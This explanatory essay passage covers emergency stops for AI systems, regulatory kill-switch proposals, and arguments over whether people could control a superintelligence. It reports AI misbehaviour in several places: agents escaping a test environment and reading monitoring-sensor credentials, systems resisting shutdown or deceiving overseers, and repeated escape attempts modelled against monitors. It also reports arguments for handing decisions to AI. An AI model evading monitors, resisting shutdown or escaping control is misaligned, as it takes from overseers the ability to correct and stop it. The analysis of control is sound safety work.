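One remedy is for regulators to require AI providers to keep weaker, safer models ready to take over temporarily, as the LessWrong post *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for Homeland Security to consider a similar requirement. Fable's users had a partial fallback because Anthropic's older models still worked. A fallback would make it easier for officials to order a stop on uncertain evidence, because a mistaken order would hurt fewer people. It helps only if the weaker model can do the essential work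 and doesn't have the same fault.

A stop can also be unjustified. The dispute over Fable 5 is hard to settle because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. If other public models could find everything the bypass revealed, the stop prevented little harm. But Anthropic was judging a risk from its own product and had a strong commercial interest in the answer. Nobody independent of both sides had the authority to decide.

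The same power could let a government punish a company it dislikes. R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. The think tank CEPA adds that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. This history is a reason to ask about the government's motives, but it doesn't show that the security concern was false. Because the order is secret, outsiders can't rule out either punishment or a real security concern.

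The AI Kill Switch Act would set clearer rules for such orders but still leave officials a lot of discretion. It defines a loss of control as any case in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include an invoice agent that pays a bill twice. The requirement that the response be proportionate offers some protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A wrongful order could last a week or more, and a week could cost a company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue almost $10 million.

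*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez proposes limits that address much of this. An emergency order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies would get a prompt review. An expiry date would have made the government justify the Fable order again or let it lapse. In a real emergency, though, an authority would have to keep its evidence current while still trying to stop the system.

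### More than one switch

Perez wants the law to require whoever controls each of the six places to be able to stop an agent there, and to do so when ordered. He would also give the responsible agency emergency power over companies that supply computing, host models or connect agents to their tools. Developers are working on similar controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems.

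Several switches are better than one only if any one of them is enough to stop the system. Suppose the model's developer, a cloud provider and a bank can each stop the invoice agent's payments, and each attempt fails one time in five. If the failures are independent, all three attempts fail only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But if each of the three controls a different part of the agent's activity and all have to act, the stop succeeds only about half the time (0.8³). Extra switches also create more chances for a wrongful stop. If each of the three mistakenly stops the agent once in ten years, the company has three wrongful stops in that time.

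The failures may not be independent either. If nobody can tell that the agent is misbehaving, none of the three will act. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause several failures at once, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. Having several switches therefore helps most when they rely on different evidence and different equipment. For example, the bank's records would show duplicate payments even if the agent had falsified the company's records.

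Perez reports that some researchers want processors to work only while they hold a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Holtman similarly suggests that an agent should stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, but with licensed chips the agent's preferences would make no difference. A rogue system would stop when its licence ran out, so the authorities wouldn't have to find it in time to switch it off, but they would still have to know which licences to withhold. If they couldn't tell which chips the system was using, they would have to either risk renewing its licence or shut down everyone else's chips too. The design also wouldn't affect processors already in use without it, and whoever controlled the renewals could shut down a rival or a critic by withholding them.

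Coordination is difficult even when nobody disputes the danger. The Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, and antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant said later that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. Perez therefore wants companies to agree, before they deploy an agent, on an interruption plan that binds everyone whose cooperation would be needed to stop it.

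## Could people control an AI far more capable than themselves?

People can halt an AI system only if they find out what it is doing and act before it can respond. A system far more capable than they are might prevent both. Nobody has tried to control such a system for long, so the arguments are still mostly theoretical. They include two attempts to prove that people would fail.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used that word for an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the broadest case that people could not control one. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asked how humanity could "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He concluded that it can't, and that people can at best make AI safer. He grants that a program that plays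 noughts and crosses is fully controllable. His argument is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder |
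| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

Further down the table, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. Yampolskiy argues that safety and control trade off against each other throughout the table. A car under explicit control carries out even foolish or malicious orders. Under delegated control, the car may look after the passenger well, but it makes the decisions for her. The two kinds of control in between offer some safety and some control but guarantee neither. He also considers merging people with machines, and expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and eventually be dropped from the combined system.

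The best response depends on why the passenger spoke. Only the first car does the right thing if a child has run into the road, but the second does better if a tyre is losing air. Designers of emergency stops usually want the second response because it ends in a safe state, but it works only if the car correctly identifies a safe place to stop. The third car raises the most concern about interruption because it acts on its own guess about the passenger's reasons. It may drive on even when she wants to stop because it has the wrong destination.

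### An order nobody can obey

To show that full explicit control is impossible, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order demands. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can't prove.

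The argument shows that no system can carry out every sentence that has the form of an order. But it applies equally to a soldier, a dog or a very simple computer program, so it can't show that AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more capable. People also lose very little control because of this limit. A car that replies "I can't do that" to a paradoxical order and waits for the next instruction is still under control in any useful sense. The argument doesn't apply to the order "Stop", which contains no paradox.

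Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is more substantial. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. The AI would serve the wishes of a humanity millions of steps removed from ours, and we might find those wishes unacceptable. He adds that an adviser with our values would be of little use, so a useful one must have different values and would end up imposing them.

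That last step is wrong, because an adviser can share someone's values and still know more. A tax adviser who wants exactly what the company wants can still save it money. But the argument does support the point that being treated well is different from being in control. Yampolskiy compares humanity with babies, whose parents are much more capable, mostly share their interests and take good care of them, but remain in charge.

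### Switching off something smarter

Yampolskiy's section on "uninterruptability" suggests that people may not be able to turn off a system that has begun to act unsafely. He relies on the argument that an advanced system would resist being turned off to reach its goals, and on the known gaps in safe interruptibility and the off-switch game. He also quotes a warning that a robot with good enough vision will see its off button and work out how to destroy it, or kill the people who could press it.

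This shows that nobody had a finished solution in 2020, but not that none exists. The gaps also concern a system's reasons for escaping a shutdown, and it would need the ability as well. If an agent can get money only through a bank connection, it can't get any when the bank refuses, whatever its incentives. A superintelligence might find another route, such as persuading a bank employee. That fear is reasonable, but Yampolskiy doesn't prove that it would happen.

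He offers a short proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. If a person could predict all its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would then be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof covers only specific decisions. Someone playing chess against a strong program can't predict its moves, but she can predict that she will lose and that the program will stop making moves if its computer loses power. Controlling an AI depends far more on predicting outcomes like these than on predicting its specific decisions.

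The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence, since they can't model one. But how detailed the model has to be depends on what people are trying to regulate. To keep a bank balance above zero, the clerk needs to understand the balance and the payments, but not how the agent thinks. If she wants to make sure that the agent never does harm of any kind, Yampolskiy's argument applies in full.

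### A perfect safety checker

The second attempted proof concerns whether people could test an AI's safety before letting it act. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine this correctly for every program and input.

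The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker, *Harm*(*R*, *D*), that always determines correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if *T* stops. It therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops.
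4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops.
5. The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

Suppose the invoice agent contains a routine that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If the routine stops, the agent sends all the company's money to a stranger. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. A checker would have to settle his conjecture to judge this agent correctly, and would have to settle every question of this kind to do the same for all agents.

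Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that its input is the state of the whole world. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program. They define containment as stopping the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, and they conclude that no algorithm can do this.

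### Particular programs

The month after the paper appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the theorem but point out that engineers need to check only the program they are building, not arbitrary programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, in which case the assumption about superintelligence would not hold.

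Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be so restricted. CSER replies that those problems aren't arbitrary either, and that a machine could solve them without running arbitrary programs.

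CSER is right about the logic, but in practice companies train models instead of writing them line by line, so nobody has a readable design to verify. Many agents can also write and run their own programs. A company could remove that ability, but its product would then lose much of what customers pay for. CSER concedes that the consequences of a complex program may be unpredictable in practice, even if no theorem shows that they must be.

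Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such questions are with busy beavers, an example that has since become evidence for both sides. Among idealised computers with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and in 2021 nobody knew whether another five-state machine could beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that none can. People can therefore solve a particular case of a problem that has no general solution, but this case took them 35 years even though the machines had only five states.

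The theorem is also weaker than it looks because it applies only to a checker that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A cautious checker could block every program that it can't prove harmless. It would stop many harmless programs, including an agent with the Goldbach routine if the conjecture is true, but it would let no harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero.

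More important for interruption, the proof concerns what people can know before a program runs. A clerk who can cut a program's power after an hour doesn't need to know whether it would ever stop by itself. She may still act too late, but that depends on speed and access, which the halting problem doesn't address.

Yampolskiy accepts that designers could in theory avoid the problem by building a particular, safe AI, but he doubts that they will. About 10,000 people attended a leading machine-learning conference, compared with perhaps 100 at its safety workshop, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at 1 per cent. Even if they were ten times as productive, the chance would be only about 9 per cent. In the other 91 per cent of cases, he says, people will face an arbitrary AI. But workshop attendance is a poor measure of who designs a company's models,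 and a program by careless researchers is still a particular program. It may be badly understood and dangerous without being arbitrary in the sense the theorem requires.

### One failure is enough

Neither proof rules out control that is imperfect but good enough. Yampolskiy describes a possible trade-off in which people give up some AI capability to keep some control, and says such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. For systems that could end humanity, however, he holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety", because every security system eventually fails and a capable adversary needs only one failure.

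An agent that can make many attempts to escape may succeed even if each one is very unlikely to work. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success. An agent that makes 50 attempts a minute makes 10,000 in 200 minutes, and its chance of succeeding at least once in that time is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

But that calculation holds only if nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shuts the agent down for good. At every attempt, a shutdown is about 100 times as likely as an escape, so the agent escapes only about 1 per cent of the time.

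| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failed attempt leads to shutdown | Agent escapes before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | about 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | about 50% |
| 1% | 0.01% | about 99% |

A more capable system would probably choose its attempts better and hide them better, which would put it lower in the table. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how quickly real ones would change as AI improves, but they show why people's success at controlling weaker systems is poor evidence that they could control much stronger ones. Also, a single failure is decisive only if people can't recover from it. The invoice agent, for example, could pay a bill twice every month for a year without ruining the company.

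### Limits and goals

Alfonseca and colleagues summarise Bostrom's two groups of methods for controlling a superintelligence. Capability control limits what the system can do. People can isolate it, control a reward that it seeks, give it poor hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, for instance by giving it moral rules or a procedure for finding better ones, training it to stay within narrow bounds, or making an already benign mind more intelligent.

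Bostrom regarded capability control methods, including off switches and tripwires, as temporary and auxiliary, partly because limiting a system conflicts with the purpose of building it. A superintelligence in a sealed room with no way to communicate might be harmless, but nobody would benefit from it. Once people let it answer questions, it can try to influence them. If they control it through a promised reward, it may doubt that they will ever deliver it. Unless people intend to keep the system confined forever, its goals have to be sound by the time it gets out.

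People can also choose an AI's goals badly. A superintelligence told to maximise happiness might destroy life on Earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts because that is more efficient. Limits on the system are therefore useful while people find out whether they chose its goals well, and a tripwire that works once may expose a fault nobody suspected. But limits can't replace good goals, because they protect people less as the system becomes more capable, while a system with the right goals has no reason to defeat them. So interruption is more useful early, when people can still fix the faults they find, than as a permanent defence against a system far more capable than they are.

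### Tools, abstention and the value of control

People might also get the benefits without creating a single system that needs controlling. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services could do what people want from a superintelligence. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as designing a circuit, and even developing better AI could be one of these tasks. If the job were paying suppliers, one service might read the bills, another match them to orders and a third draft a list of payments for the clerk to send. None of them would have a long-term project that a shutdown could disrupt.

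In comments that Yampolskiy reproduces, Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that "just build tools, not agents" is tenable, and thought that to the extent it is, tools pose much the same hazards as agents. Somebody has to connect the services, and a program that chooses which ones to call in pursuit of a goal is itself an agent. Drexler's proposal is still a good answer to the claim that high capability requires an uncontrollable agent. It is a weaker answer to the competitive pressure to use agents, since a company that lets an agent send payments saves a clerk's wages.

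Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks people should keep control by not building the dangerous systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and proposes limits on computing power to prevent it. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack one of the three. People would be interrupting the project before there is a running system that might resist, but they would have to control everyone who might build one. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even an AI proven safe would not solve the problem, because somebody could remove its safeguards and spread the altered copy too widely to recall. Limits on computing power would help against such copies only while they need a lot of it.

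The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether people should always want complete control. In *A New Control Problem?* (2022), he points out that self-control is a virtue, while complete control over another person is wrong. The more a robot resembles a human, the more troubling it is, at least symbolically, to want to control it completely. If an AI is more like an extension of its user, controlling it may be a form of self-control. Nyholm's argument doesn't require robots to have feelings, and it has little bearing on an invoice agent. But it does show that more control is not automatically better, and that it matters who has it. Yampolskiy makes the related point that people are unsafe themselves, so a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be as dangerous as whoever gave it orders.

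### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the issue in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said the industry had silently agreed that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", he said, and not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's article *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view and not necessarily his employer's.

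On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that a common view inside Anthropic was that superintelligent systems should have some decision-making power. Some employees, she wrote, believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. They reasoned that once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example was self-driving cars.

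Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people then made worse decisions.

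Anthropic's rivals had already objected to the general idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and reports that Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks.

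Amodei defended himself by distinguishing governing from doing a job. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He also thought people might need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors. He then accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

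The two camps' stated positions on governance are close. Altman had used the same words as Amodei, "terrible idea", for a gradual handover of society's future. All the companies involved sell systems that take over more and more work, so each has a commercial interest in how the public understands the question. Amodei's distinction is useful for a car, whose passenger can take back the wheel as long as she still knows how to drive. It is much less clear for distributing an economy's resources, which is both a job and a form of government. A better test than the type of task may be whether people could reverse the delegation a year later, and how hard that would be.

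On 30 November, OpenAI followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, that calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI is trying to build such systems, yet it makes the same point that Yampolskiy does about babies and parents.

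Under the proposal, companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

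The proposal says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't say where that threshold should lie, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't. A perplexity score can't show whether people can still monitor a model, because predicting text well is different from evading a monitor. People would need monitors that the model couldn't tamper with, but in the summer OpenAI's test agents had read the credentials for its monitoring sensors.
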